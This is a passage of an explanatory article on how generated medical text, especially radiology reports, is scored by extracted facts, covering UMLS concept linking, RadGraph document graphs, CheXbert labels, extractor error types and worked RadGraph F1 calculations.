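# Scoring generated medical text by extracted facts and knowledge graphs

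## What does it mean to score a medical text by its facts?

Fact-based scoring methods grade medical text written by software. A person or a program picks out the medical facts in the generated text (the *candidate text*) and checks them against other facts, most often those in a *reference text* that a physician wrote about the same patient. The score is based on how many facts match, are wrong or are missing. Researchers use automatic versions to compare text generators, because clinicians cannot read every output.

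Most of the work concerns four kinds of text. A radiology report describes what an image shows, usually under "findings", and then gives a short "impression". A visit note records a consultation between doctor and patient, and software can write one from a transcript. A discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay. *A Survey on Medical Document Summarization* (Jain, Jangra and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a summary of many documents, from nursing notes to laboratory results. The fourth kind is the answer to a medical question, for which there may be no patient record.

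### Why shared words are a poor guide

The older scores count matching words. BLEU measures how many of the candidate's n-grams (runs of up to four consecutive words) also occur in the reference. ROUGE makes similar counts, but often measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate.

"There is a pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) and "There is no pleural effusion" share four of their five words, so the word overlap is 80% in both directions, although one sentence reports a disease and the other rules it out. Real reports contain such pairs. *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020) uses "small bilateral pleural effusions" and "No pleural effusions" to illustrate a rule for finding contradictory sentences. Under that rule, two sentences contradict each other if they name the same medical items and one is negated,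 so shared vocabulary is part of the evidence for a contradiction.

Longer n-grams do not fix the method. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) pointed out that the negating word and the disease can be far apart. In "No focal consolidation, pneumothorax or pleural effusion", no run of four words contains both "no" and "effusion".

Scores based on word counts can also be too low when two sentences mean the same thing. *Automatic Medical Report Generation* (2024) gives the example of "The heart is within normal size and contour" and "No cardiomegaly observed", which have an overlap score of zero.

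BERTScore partly fixes this second problem. It gives each word an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the word and its context. It then compares words by how similar their embeddings are, so a synonym can earn credit. But the output is still a single number, and *RadOT-Eval* (2026) argues that such scores do not show which pieces of information differ. A reader who sees 0.91 cannot tell whether different phrasing or a missed tumour lowered the score.

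Word overlap can still be useful. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2023) found that ROUGE scores closely tracked human fact counts on one set of long visit notes.

### Four ways to cut up a text

To count the facts in a text, researchers first have to define a fact. The examples below split the report passage "Small left pleural effusion, unchanged. No pneumothorax" into facts in the four ways they use.

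| Unit | What the passage becomes | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Disease labels from a fixed list | Pleural effusion: present. Pneumothorax: absent. | Size, side, change over time, and any finding outside the list |
| Vocabulary concepts | One identifier for pleural effusion, another for pneumothorax | Links between concepts; negation too, unless the software records it separately |
| Document graph | "Small" modifies "effusion"; "effusion" is located at "left pleura"; "pneumothorax" carries the mark "absent" | Anything for which the scheme has no type of item or link |
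| Atomic claims | "Small left pleural effusion, unchanged"; "No pneumothorax" | Little of the wording, but the comparison now needs judgment |

Disease labels are the simplest unit. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* compared reports on 14 categories, covering chest diseases and support devices such as tubes. Labels are easy to compare because each one either matches or doesn't, but a trace of fluid and a massive effusion get the same label. Somebody also has to build the list and the software that fills it in. As late as 2024, *Automatic Medical Report Generation* found no comparable labelling tool for other body parts, other kinds of image or languages other than English.

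A *document graph* holds the *entities* in one text (spans of words that name a finding, a body part, a drug and so on) and the *relations* between them, which are labelled links such as "located at". RadGraph is a widely used scheme for radiology. If a report mentions a left effusion, the graph links "left" to the effusion, whereas a bare list of concepts would not show which finding "left" describes.

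An *atomic claim* is a short statement of a single medical fact. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) gives a good working definition in its instructions to a language model that extracts these claims. Each claim must state one finding about one anatomical entity, including any side, size, severity or comparison to an earlier image that the report gives for it. The model must keep words like "no" and "possible" exactly as written, and may not add or infer anything.

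Claims rarely match word for word, so the comparison relies on *entailment*, the judgment that a text supports a statement rather than contradicting it or leaving it open. *RadMatch* (2026) describes RadFact, a scoring method that runs this check in both directions. Candidate claims that the reference does not support may be inventions, and reference claims that the candidate does not support are probably omissions. A person or model has to decide whether "mild cardiac enlargement" supports "the heart is slightly large", and that decision can be wrong.

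### Names, concepts and two kinds of graph

Vocabulary concepts usually come from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains. Its central part, the Metathesaurus, groups terms from many medical vocabularies by meaning. NLM defines a Metathesaurus concept as a single meaning together with every name for it in any source, formal or casual, and each concept has its own identifier. For example, "heart attack", "myocardial infarction", "infarction of heart" and "cardiovascular stroke" all have the identifier C0027051 (Zheng, Abeysinghe and Cui, 2021, *Identification of missing concepts in biomedical terminologies using sequence-based formal concept analysis*). Each concept also has at least one *semantic type*, a broad category, which for this one is "Disease or Syndrome".

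So if a physician writes "myocardial infarction" and the software writes "heart attack", the identifiers match perfectly even though BLEU finds no words in common. This depends on *entity linking*, the step that assigns a span of text to the right identifier. There are many identifiers to choose from. According to NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026), the Metathesaurus now has about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 source vocabularies, or roughly five names per concept.

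The Metathesaurus also records relationships between concepts, as NLM's *UMLS Metathesaurus Browser* explains, so it can be used as a *medical knowledge graph*, a store of general medical knowledge in the form of linked concepts. Like a document graph, it consists of items and labelled links, but it contains nothing about any patient. It might link heart failure to pleural effusion in general, whereas a document graph might link a particular patient's effusion to the left pleura. If a report wrongly places that effusion on the right, comparing it with the document graph of the reference can expose the mistake. The knowledge graph can't, because effusions do occur on the right. It can help check general statements, such as a chatbot's answer about what a drug treats, and *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses one for that purpose.

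### Correct compared with what?

Researchers use "factual correctness" to mean three different things: that the generated text agrees with the reference text, that the patient's record supports it, or that it is medically true.

Suppose a record contains a typing error, metformin 5,000 mg a day where the doctor meant 500, and the software copies it into a discharge summary. The summary agrees with the record, but the dose is badly wrong medically. If the physician caught the error when writing the reference, the summary disagrees with the reference too. *SCOPE* (2025) reserves *factuality* for agreement with world knowledge and *faithfulness* for agreement with the input. It notes that a model can also produce text that is factual but unfaithful, for instance by adding true information that the input never contained.

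The first two questions often have different answers. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) studied 200 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. They split the physicians' discharge summaries into 33,522 facts, looked for each one in the patient's earlier notes, and found support for only 18.8%. Even a generator that reproduced every supported fact would miss more than four fifths of the facts in the reference summaries.

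Their counts for one generator, Llama-3.3-70B, show what this does to a score. Its summaries contained 10,417 facts:

- 3,240 had support in the notes and also matched the physician's summary;
- 3,574 had support in the notes but were absent from the physician's summary;
- 946 matched the physician's summary although the check found no support in the notes;
- 2,657 had neither.

The two questions have different answers for 43% of the facts. About 40% of this generator's facts are right when graded against the reference, and 65% when graded against the notes. The exact figures call for some caution because a language model both split the text into facts and checked them, and it accepted only direct support. If it overlooked passages in long notes, the 18.8% would be too low. Dua and colleagues also stress that a physician's fact without support in the notes need not be an error. It may come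 from a bedside conversation or a decision the physician made on the day of discharge.

The third question is difficult because medicine changes. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025) defines factuality as correctness verifiable against established clinical knowledge, but acknowledges a grey area where guidelines evolve or experts disagree.

Some studies score these questions separately, while others combine them. *RAG-Enhanced Open SLMs for Hypertension Management Chatbots* tests small language models that answer patients' questions about high blood pressure using retrieved documents. Its first score is the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved documents support. This score doesn't compare the answer with medical guidelines or with what a clinician would have answered, so the study adds a single rating from 1 to 5 for both. Readers can't tell from a low rating alone which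 of the two the answer failed to match.

### Counting facts by hand

Automatic scores imitate something that people can do by hand. Ben Abacha and colleagues had three trained annotators with a medical background write out the facts in each generated note and each reference note, then sort them into four categories. A *correct* fact agrees with the conversation and the reference. An *incorrect* fact misstates something in the source, such as a dose or a date. A *hallucinated* fact has no basis in the source, and an *omitted* fact belongs in the note but is missing.

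Say the reference note contains 10 facts. The candidate contains 8, of which 6 are correct, one has the wrong dose and one is an invented penicillin allergy. Three reference facts are missing altogether. Then:

- factual precision = correct facts / candidate facts = 6/8 = 0.75
- factual recall = correct facts / reference facts = 6/10 = 0.60
- hallucination rate = hallucinated facts / candidate facts = 1/8 = 0.125
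- omission rate = omitted facts / reference facts = 3/10 = 0.30

*F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. It is closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average would be, so a generator can't get a high F1 by producing one safe sentence or by including every statement it can generate.

The wrong dose lowers precision but does not raise the hallucination rate as defined here. *Faithful AI in Medicine* (Xie, Schenck and colleagues, 2023) treats statements that contradict the source and statements that the source can neither confirm nor refute as two types of the same problem, which some studies call hallucination. Under that wider definition, the rate for the same note doubles to 0.25. Such differences in definition are one reason to be wary of published rates, which range from 1.47% to 61.6% depending on the task and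 the evaluation method, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026).

People also disagree about where one fact stops and the next begins. In *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries*, Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021) asked three general practitioners to count the facts in 40 short machine-written summaries of clinical reports, and deliberately left "medical fact" vague. In a sentence about an 83-year-old diabetic woman who wanted foot care, the doctors counted two, five and three facts. Agreement on the number of facts in a generated summary was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). But alpha was between 0.87 and 0.90 for precision, recall and F1.

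This is presumably because a doctor who splits the text into more facts increases both the numerator and the denominator, so the difference mostly cancels, though not always. If the software gets only the woman's age wrong, the doctor with two facts marks one false and gives a score of 0.5, while the doctor with five marks one false and gives 0.8. Moramarco and colleagues had few errors of this kind to test, because the summaries were largely copied from the reports.

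Their study also shows why agreement with the reference should be measured separately from support in the source. They computed precision against the reference and, separately, *accuracy*, the share of generated facts that are correct according to the full clinical report. A baseline that copied the first three sentences of each report had an accuracy of 1.0 but a precision of 0.44, because the reference left out more than half of the facts it copied.

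A more recent approach chooses the facts in advance. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians list the key facts that a discharge summary ought to contain, and a majority vote of several language models determines whether each one is there. To test the models' verdicts, seven physicians voted on the same question, and the two majorities agreed closely. A fixed list avoids disagreements over how to split sentences into facts and focuses the score on what matters to the next doctor. But the score measures only recall, so an invented allergy elsewhere in the summary would not lower it.

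### Comparing a score with clinicians

To test an automatic score, researchers compute it for many texts and compare the results with clinicians' error counts for the same texts. In ReXVal, a widely used dataset, six radiologists counted the errors in four candidate reports for each of 50 reference reports (*ReEvalMed*, 2025). Researchers then measure the agreement with two statistics.

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line, from -1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear trend) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Because it uses the size of the numbers, a few very bad reports can dominate it.

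*Kendall's tau* uses only the order in which the score and the clinicians rank the texts. It is the number of pairs of texts they rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Four texts make six pairs, so if five agree and one is reversed, tau is (5 - 1)/6, or about 0.67. Real error counts contain many ties, which an adjusted version, tau-b, accounts for.

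The sign matters for both statistics. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) correlates scores with the number of errors that radiologists found. A good score should fall as errors rise, so its tau is *negative*.

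## How does software extract medical facts, and how often is it wrong?

A score can only compare the facts that an extractor finds. To extract the fact in "no evidence of pneumothorax", the software has to find the span "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall), work out which condition it names and mark that condition as absent. For a document graph, it must also link the span to others, such as one that names a body part. Any of these steps can fail, and the score can't show whether an error came from the extractor or the text generator.

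### Dictionary matching: MetaMap and QuickUMLS

The oldest extractors look words up in a medical vocabulary. MetaMap, from the NLM, splits a sentence into phrases and generates variants of each phrase, including other spellings, inflections, synonyms and abbreviations. It then retrieves the UMLS names that contain those variants, scores how well each name covers the phrase, and outputs the identifier of the best match.

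QuickUMLS does less linguistic work. It takes runs of words from the text, compares their letters with UMLS names, and accepts a name if the similarity passes a threshold, which the user sets between 0.6 and 1.0. A common measure of similarity cuts each string into overlapping three-letter pieces:

similarity = pieces that both strings contain / distinct pieces in the two strings together

"Cariomegaly", a misspelling of "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) from a real report, shares 7 of 12 pieces with the correct word. Its score of 0.58 is below even the lowest threshold. "Hyperthyroidism" (an overactive thyroid) and "hypothyroidism" (an underactive one) share 9 of 16 pieces, or 0.56, so a threshold low enough to accept the misspelling would come very close to treating these two conditions as the same.

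Tests also show this trade-off. In *Clinical Concept Extraction with Lexical Semantics to Support Automatic Annotation*, Abbas, Afzal and colleagues (2021) tested their own UMLS matcher on hospital notes in which annotators had marked every problem, treatment and test. Exact matching had a precision of 88% but a recall of only 45%. Approximate matching raised recall to 64% and lowered precision to 72%. Using both, the system reached an F1 of 73%, about 13 points above QuickUMLS. Abbas and colleagues also cite an earlier test of MetaMap on the same collection, which found a precision of 47% and a recall of 36%. That works out to an F1 of about 41%.

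I wouldn't read the MetaMap figure as the share of medical terms it gets right.

MetaMap's categories don't match the annotators' definitions of a problem or a test, so some of its "errors" are disagreements about what to mark. But the evaluation checked only the category, so a program could pass with the wrong identifier.

### Trained entity linkers: scispaCy and MedCAT

A word's spelling doesn't show which of its meanings is intended. When Abbas and colleagues looked up "stress", the UMLS returned four concepts, one of them a stomach medicine called "Stress bismuth subsalicylate". Their system chooses a category by a vote among the retrieved concepts, which gives "problem". The vote doesn't take the surrounding sentence into account, so "stress" is labeled a problem whether a patient feels stress or has a stress test.

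Trained linkers use machine learning for parts of this job. scispaCy, a software library from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a neural network trained on annotated biomedical text to mark spans that look like entities. Its linker then compares the three-letter sequences in each span with those in UMLS names, so the choice of identifier still depends mostly on spelling.

Researchers at King's College London developed MedCAT, which uses context to work out which concept an ambiguous mention refers to. It first learns which words tend to surround each concept, using mentions that have only one possible meaning. It then compares the words around an ambiguous mention with those it has learned for each candidate concept and picks the closest match. This stage needs no hand-labelled text, though clinicians can correct the output to train the tool further.

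Neither tool has a single accuracy figure that holds across uses, because accuracy depends on the vocabulary, the type of note and, for MedCAT, the text it was trained on. Detecting negation also requires a separate component.

### Fourteen labels: CheXbert

A report labeller fills in a fixed form instead of using identifiers. The usual form for chest X-rays has 14 entries: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema, enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened middle of the chest), fracture, lung lesion, lung opacity, pleural effusion, other pleural findings, pneumonia, pneumothorax, support devices and "no finding". The labeller marks each of the first 13 as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, and "no finding" as either positive or blank.

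An earlier program, the CheXpert labeller, filled in this form using hand-made lists of phrases and grammar rules for negation and doubt. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) replaced the rules with BERT, a language model that turns the whole report into one embedding. Fourteen small classifiers then each use that embedding to fill in one line of the form.

Smit and colleagues first trained the model to copy the rule-based labeller, using a pool of about 190,000 reports from Stanford Hospital. They then trained it on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled, plus a copy of each, machine-translated into German and back. The translation introduced new wording, such as "broken ribs" for "rib fracture", and some nonsense, such as "costophrine".

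On 687 reports from a Boston hospital, CheXbert reached an average F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the rules. Smit and colleagues also scored one radiologist against a second radiologist's labels and got 0.805, so CheXbert agreed with the second radiologist about as well as the first did. F1 varied widely between categories. It was 0.940 for atelectasis and 0.928 for pneumothorax, but 0.664 for lung lesion, a category that includes possible tumours, and 0.534 for other pleural findings.

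### The RadGraph scheme

Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, wanted to keep the details that a form with 14 lines discards. In their scheme, each entity has one of four types:

- **Anatomy**: a body part, such as "lung".
- **Observation, definitely present**: a visual feature, disease process or diagnosis that the report affirms.
- **Observation, uncertain**: one that the report hedges.
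- **Observation, definitely absent**: one that the report denies.

Three directed relations connect the entities. *Suggestive of* runs from one observation to another that the radiologist infers from it. *Located at* runs from an observation to an anatomy entity. *Modify* runs between two observations or two anatomy entities, and means that the first narrows or grades the second. Descriptive words are also entities, so "small" is an observation and "left" is an anatomy entity.

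Here is an invented sentence, annotated by hand under these rules: "Patchy opacity in the left lower lobe may represent pneumonia, no pleural effusion."

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| patchy (observation, present) | modify | opacity (observation, present) |
| opacity (observation, present) | located at | lobe (anatomy) |
| left (anatomy) | modify | lobe (anatomy) |
| lower (anatomy) | modify | lobe (anatomy) |
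| opacity (observation, present) | suggestive of | pneumonia (observation, uncertain) |
| effusion (observation, absent) | located at | pleural (anatomy) |

The graph has eight entities and six relations. "May represent" and "no" do not appear in it because the entity types express their meaning. If the software misses "no", the entities and relations stay the same, but one entity's type changes from absent to present, which reverses the finding.

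### RadGraph's data and accuracy

Three radiologists annotated the data. The development set has 500 chest X-ray reports from the Boston hospital, each annotated by one radiologist. It contains 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations. Jain and colleagues trained several models on this set, and the best one finds entities and relations jointly. They ran it on 220,763 further reports and extracted about 6 million entities and 4 million relations.

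The test set has 50 reports from Boston and 50 from Stanford, and two radiologists independently annotated each report. An entity counts as correct only if its boundaries and type are both right, and a relation counts only if both of its entities and its label are right. In the table below, the radiologists' F1 is their agreement with each other, and the model's F1 is its average agreement with the two radiologists.

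| | Boston, model | Boston, radiologists | Stanford, model | Stanford, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entities | 0.940 | 0.988 | 0.905 | 0.928 |
| Absent observations | 0.952 | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.960 |
| Uncertain observations | 0.700 | 0.953 | 0.714 | 0.757 |
| All relations | 0.823 | 0.947 | 0.725 | 0.745 |
| "Suggestive of" relations | 0.685 | 0.830 | 0.588 | 0.592 |

The model's relation F1 falls by about 0.10 at the second hospital, but the radiologists' falls by 0.20. Cohen's kappa for the radiologists' relations, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), drops from 0.841 to 0.397. The two radiologists often drew different graphs from the same sentence, so the Stanford result is weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

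Many of these differences would not matter to a doctor. For "bands of coarse linear opacity", one radiologist attached all three descriptive words directly to "opacity". The other linked the words in a chain, where "bands" modifies "coarse", "coarse" modifies "linear" and "linear" modifies "opacity". For "right greater than left pleural effusions", the scheme has no single correct answer.

Scoring requires the software to read both the candidate and the reference, and it can make errors in either. Suppose both texts state the same fact in different words, and the model extracts a relation correctly 82% of the time. If its errors in the two texts were unrelated, it would get the relation right in both only 0.82 × 0.82 = 67% of the time. With Stanford's 0.73, it would be 53%. The true figures are probably better, because similar sentences tend to produce similar errors, and an error that occurs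 in both texts still counts as a match. This also gives a generator that copies the physician's phrasing an advantage over one that says the same thing differently.

### RadGraph2 and RadGraph-XL

Radiologists routinely compare an image with earlier ones, but the original scheme has no special way to record change. *RadGraph2* (Khanna, Dejl and colleagues, 2023) adds eight entity types for change. Four describe a condition that appears, worsens, improves or resolves. Three describe a device, such as a feeding tube, that appears, moves or disappears, and the last means "no change". In "opacity has completely cleared", for example, the new scheme labels "cleared" as a resolution.

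They revised the 600 existing annotated reports and added 200 more. Their best model reached a relation F1 of 0.879 on Boston reports and 0.739 on Stanford reports. Some of the new types are very rare. The training data contain 23 resolutions and the test data only one, too few to measure how well the model recognises that a problem has gone away.

On the labels that both schemes share, the results are mixed. Relation F1 rose from 0.823 to 0.874 in Boston and from 0.725 to 0.746 at Stanford, and F1 for uncertain observations rose by about 0.10 at both. But F1 for absent observations fell from 0.952 to 0.813 in Boston and from 0.910 to 0.823 at Stanford. This is a serious drawback for a scoring tool, because radiologists use much of a chest X-ray report to rule things out. In the original Boston test reports, nearly a fifth of all entities were absent observations.

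Khanna and colleagues also report almost perfect agreement between annotators, with a kappa of at least 0.994. The agreement is presumably this high mostly because the annotators started from existing annotations and were told to edit as little as possible outside the mentions of change.

RadGraph-XL extends the data beyond chest X-rays to CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis and MRI scans of the brain. According to *HARE* (2025), it covers more than 2,300 reports with 410,000 entities and relations, or about 178 per report, compared with 51 in the original development set. The dataset dates from 2024, and Delbrouck released the annotations on PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, in September 2025 (*RadGraph-XL*, 2025).

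### Language models as extractors

General-purpose language models can extract facts without a training set for the task. They can split a text into atomic claims or build a graph directly.

In *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Das, Atmakuri and colleagues built graphs from 40 reports on patients with pancreatic or breast cancer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the facts as triples of an entity, an attribute and a value, and mapped them to standard vocabularies. It also proposed relations, which OpenAI's GPT-4o refined. xAI's Grok 3 then altered each relation and looked for contradictions.

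About 73% of the extracted attributes were correct. Only 7 of the more than 4,100 attributes were hallucinated, so nearly all the errors concerned things that the reports did mention. The errors in relations were more varied. Some relations were vague, some claimed a cause without support, such as blood pressure that "leads to" other diseases, and some misused a precise term such as "contraindicates". The models also overused catch-all links such as "indicates" and "influences".

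The same paper gives a factual accuracy of 98 to 100% for Gemini. The 73% appears to come from matching the extracted values against the words of the report, and the higher figure from language models checking each other's work. Das and colleagues acknowledge that expert validation remains essential. Until that is done, 73% is the safer figure to quote, although it isn't based on the judgment of radiologists or oncologists either.

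Open-ended graphs also make scoring harder. RadGraph has three relation labels, but these graphs use 1,346 different labels and properties for the pancreatic cancer reports and 1,520 for the breast cancer reports. If one text's graph contains "confirms" and the other's contains "verifies", a program that compares labels finds no match.

*PromptRad* (Lin, Lo and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test for simple labels. It compared several extractors on 325 liver CT reports in which two senior radiologists had marked seven findings. The average F1 across the findings was 67.8% for MetaMap and 76.6% for NegBio, which adds grammar rules for negation. GPT-4 reached 88.7% with no examples. It dates from 2023, so current models may well do better.

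### The types of error

Negation is the most dangerous kind of error, because it turns a healthy result into a disease. These cases come from Smit and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and Jain and colleagues:

| Words in the report | What the extractor recorded | What the radiologists recorded |
|---|---|---|
| "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" | CheXpert labeller: fracture present | Absent |
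| "heart size is slightly larger but still within normal range" | CheXpert labeller: cardiomegaly present | Absent |
| "interval removal of PICC lines" | CheXpert labeller: support device present | Absent |
| "No imaging evidence of cirrhosis of liver" | NegBio: cirrhosis present | Absent |
| "R/O metastasis in the anterior abdominal wall" | NegBio: metastasis present | Absent |
| "with suggestion of osteopenia" | RadGraph model: uncertain | Present |

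The first case depends on scope, meaning which words a negation applies to. "No" applies to both items in the list, but the labeller had no rule for that construction. The next two cases contain no negating word, so the reader has to know what "removal" (here, of a catheter) and "within normal range" imply. CheXbert got both of those cases right.

Negation rules can also fail on very simple text. NegBio analyses the grammar of a sentence, but radiologists often write fragments such as "No liver cirrhosis." NegBio's negation rules did not improve F1 on metastasis, where NegBio and MetaMap both scored 27.5%.

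*Uncertainty* is difficult partly because it is rare, with uncertain observations making up fewer than 5% of the entities in RadGraph's training data. People also disagree about it. In the osteopenia (low bone density) example, a radiologist took "with suggestion of" to mean that the condition was present. Some evaluations count every uncertain label as positive, which hides these errors and loses the distinction between "pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia".

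*Abbreviations* can make software miss a fact or reverse its meaning. In the liver reports, patients who had been treated for a tumour could often be identified only by "TACE" or "RFA", the names of two procedures. A search for the category's name found none of them, and MetaMap's F1 for that category was 48.6%. "R/O" stands for "rule out", and the radiologists in this study read it as a negative. Elsewhere, a doctor may write "R/O metastasis" because they suspect a metastasis and still need to exclude it, so the correct label depends on how the hospital uses the term.

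*Ambiguous terms* affect trained models and annotators as well as dictionaries. In "pleural tube", one RadGraph annotator labeled "pleural" as a body part and another labeled it as a type of tube. Jain and colleagues consider the second label correct, because a misplaced pleural tube may not be in the pleura.

*Wrong span boundaries* can split one concept into pieces, so that "blood pressure" becomes "blood" and "pressure". Abbas and colleagues' matcher looks up sequences of at most four words, so it can't match the whole of their five-word example, "overall left ventricular systolic function". Under RadGraph's strict scoring, a boundary error also makes every relation attached to the entity count as wrong. One radiologist marked "cephalad portion" (the part nearer the head) as one entity and another marked it as two, which the test counted as a disagreement.

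Any vocabulary has *missing concepts*. In *Knowledge grounded medical dialogue generation using augmented graphs*, Varshney, Zafar and colleagues (2023) used QuickUMLS to extract concepts from conversations between patients and doctors, but had to train a separate model to find medical entities that the UMLS lacked. RadGraph needs no vocabulary, but its model does worse on words that are rare in reports, such as "fat pad".

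Finally, the score does not cover *ignored sections*. RadGraph's scheme covers the findings and the impression, but not the patient's history or the comparison with earlier examinations. If a generator invents a history of lung cancer in the history section, the graph will not contain it. Even within the covered sections, annotators marked nothing in about 12% of the sentences in the development reports and 29% in the Stanford test reports. Many of these sentences may contain no findings, but a score based on the graph misses any they do contain.

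### A new hospital, specialty or language

An extractor learns the writing habits in its training reports, so it can be less accurate on reports from another hospital. CheXbert, which was trained on Stanford reports, had an F1 of 0.912 on 250 held-out reports from Stanford and 0.798 on reports from Boston. Part of that gap comes from how the scores were measured. Smit and colleagues used the 250 Stanford reports to choose the best version of the model, which inflated the Stanford score, and agreement between two radiologists was only 0.805, which limits how high the Boston score can go. RadGraph was trained on Boston reports, and its score for extracting relations fell by a similar amount on reports from Stanford.

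Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, developed a report generator and tested it on American reports and on reports from 27 Chinese hospitals. They used CheXbert for the American reports, but its performance varied on the Chinese hospitals' data, so they built a new labeller for that data using a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

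This was a sensible fix, but it makes the two sets of label scores hard to compare, because a difference between them could come from the generator or the labeller. Bai and colleagues kept RadGraph for both datasets, and their generator's RadGraph score (a measure of how far two document graphs match) was 25.8 on the American reports and 58.6 on the Chinese hospitals' reports. The generator's last stage of training used reports from those Chinese hospitals, which may explain much of the gap. But RadGraph was trained only on reports from Boston, and its accuracy on the new data could also affect the result.

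A new specialty can make the scheme itself unsuitable. In a pathologist's report on tissue examined under a microscope, the diagnosis and the results of chemical stains matter more than the location of an opacity. *HARE* therefore defines new entities for pathology reports instead of reusing RadGraph's. A new language is even harder for a model trained only on English, which needs either a translated report or new training data.

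Adapting an extractor to one hospital may take only a few dozen labelled reports, at least for a short list of labels. Lin and colleagues used a small language model that completes the sentence "The radiology report is related to" with the name of a finding or one of its UMLS synonyms. The model reached an average F1 of 89.2%, slightly above GPT-4, with 32 labelled reports from the hospital and an automatically chosen version of that sentence. With more than 128 labelled reports, both this method and ordinary training of the same model passed 90%.

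## How do two extracted graphs become one score?

Once the extractor has turned the candidate and the reference into document graphs, a program counts what the two graphs share. For chest X-ray reports, the usual result is RadGraph F1. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives the rules:

1. Two entities match if they have the same words and the same type, such as "effusion" as a present observation.
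2. Two relations match if they have the same label and run from the same entity to the same entity.
3. The program computes one F1 for the entities and another for the relations.
4. The score is the average of these two values.

A convenient way to write F1, which gives the same result as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is:

F1 = 2 × matches / (items in the candidate graph + items in the reference graph)

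### A wrong report can outscore a correct one

In this example, the reference is "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." One candidate wrongly writes "right" for "left". Another is correct but worded differently: "Minor fluid in the left pleural space. No pneumothorax." The graphs below are annotated by hand under the RadGraph scheme, and the actual model might divide the phrases differently.

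| Text | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | small, effusion (present); left, pleural (anatomy); pneumothorax (absent) | small modifies effusion; left modifies pleural; effusion located at pleural |
| Wrong side | small, effusion (present); right, pleural (anatomy); pneumothorax (absent) | small modifies effusion; right modifies pleural; effusion located at pleural |
| Correct rewording | minor, fluid (present); left, pleural, space (anatomy); pneumothorax (absent) | minor modifies fluid; left modifies space; pleural modifies space; fluid located at space |

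For the candidate with the wrong side, 4 of 5 entities and 2 of 3 relations match:

- entity F1 = 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.80
- relation F1 = 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67
- RadGraph F1 = (0.80 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.73

The correct rewording shares only "left", "pleural" and "pneumothorax" with the reference, and none of its relations has the same two ends:

- entity F1 = 2 × 3 / (6 + 5) = 0.55
- relation F1 = 0
- RadGraph F1 = (0.55 + 0) / 2 = 0.27

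A doctor who relied on the first candidate might put a needle into the wrong side of the chest. The second candidate would mislead nobody, but it scores less than half as high.

The rewording's exact score depends on the annotation. If "pleural space" is a single entity, the score falls to 0.20. If "left" modifies "pleural" instead of "space", one relation matches and the score rises to 0.42. Radiologists disagree about attachments like these, but under all three annotations the correct text scores well below the wrong one.

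A candidate that reads "Small left pleural effusion. Pneumothorax." falsely reports a collapsed lung but still scores 0.90 under the same arithmetic. "Pneumothorax" has no relations here, so the mistake affects only the entity half of the average.

Matching by words can also miss an error. Suppose the reference describes a small left effusion and a large right one, and the candidate swaps the sizes. Both graphs contain "small modifies effusion", "large modifies effusion", "left modifies pleural" and "right modifies pleural". The candidate scores 1 because the comparison does not distinguish one effusion from the other.

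### CheXbert vector similarity

CheXbert vector similarity compares the 14 labels instead of a graph. As Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Knowledge Gaps in Radiology Report Generation Models through Knowledge Graphs*, describe it, each report becomes a list of 14 numbers that show which labels apply. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = sum of the products of matching entries / (length of list A × length of list B)

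"Length" here means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the reference has an effusion and an enlarged heart, and the candidate has only the effusion, the similarity is 1 / (√2 × 1), or about 0.71.

In the worked example, the reference and the candidate with the wrong side both have one positive label, pleural effusion, so their similarity is 1. The correct rewording also gets 1 if CheXbert recognises "fluid in the left pleural space" as an effusion. This score therefore allows for new wording but can't detect a wrong side, because no label records the side.

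Xu and colleagues use the same name for the cosine between the embeddings that the CheXbert model computes for the two reports. Those embeddings can differ even when all 14 labels agree, and their entries don't correspond to named conditions, so a reader can't trace a low score to a particular disease.

A related score, CheXbert F1, counts matching labels, and its value depends on which labels are included. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) reports that one generator scored 62.2 out of 100 on five common conditions and 56.0 on all the conditions.

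### Several scores share the name RadGraph F1

Delbrouck and colleagues also defined three variants of the graph score. Each makes a single list of items per text and computes one F1 from the two lists. They usually go by these names:

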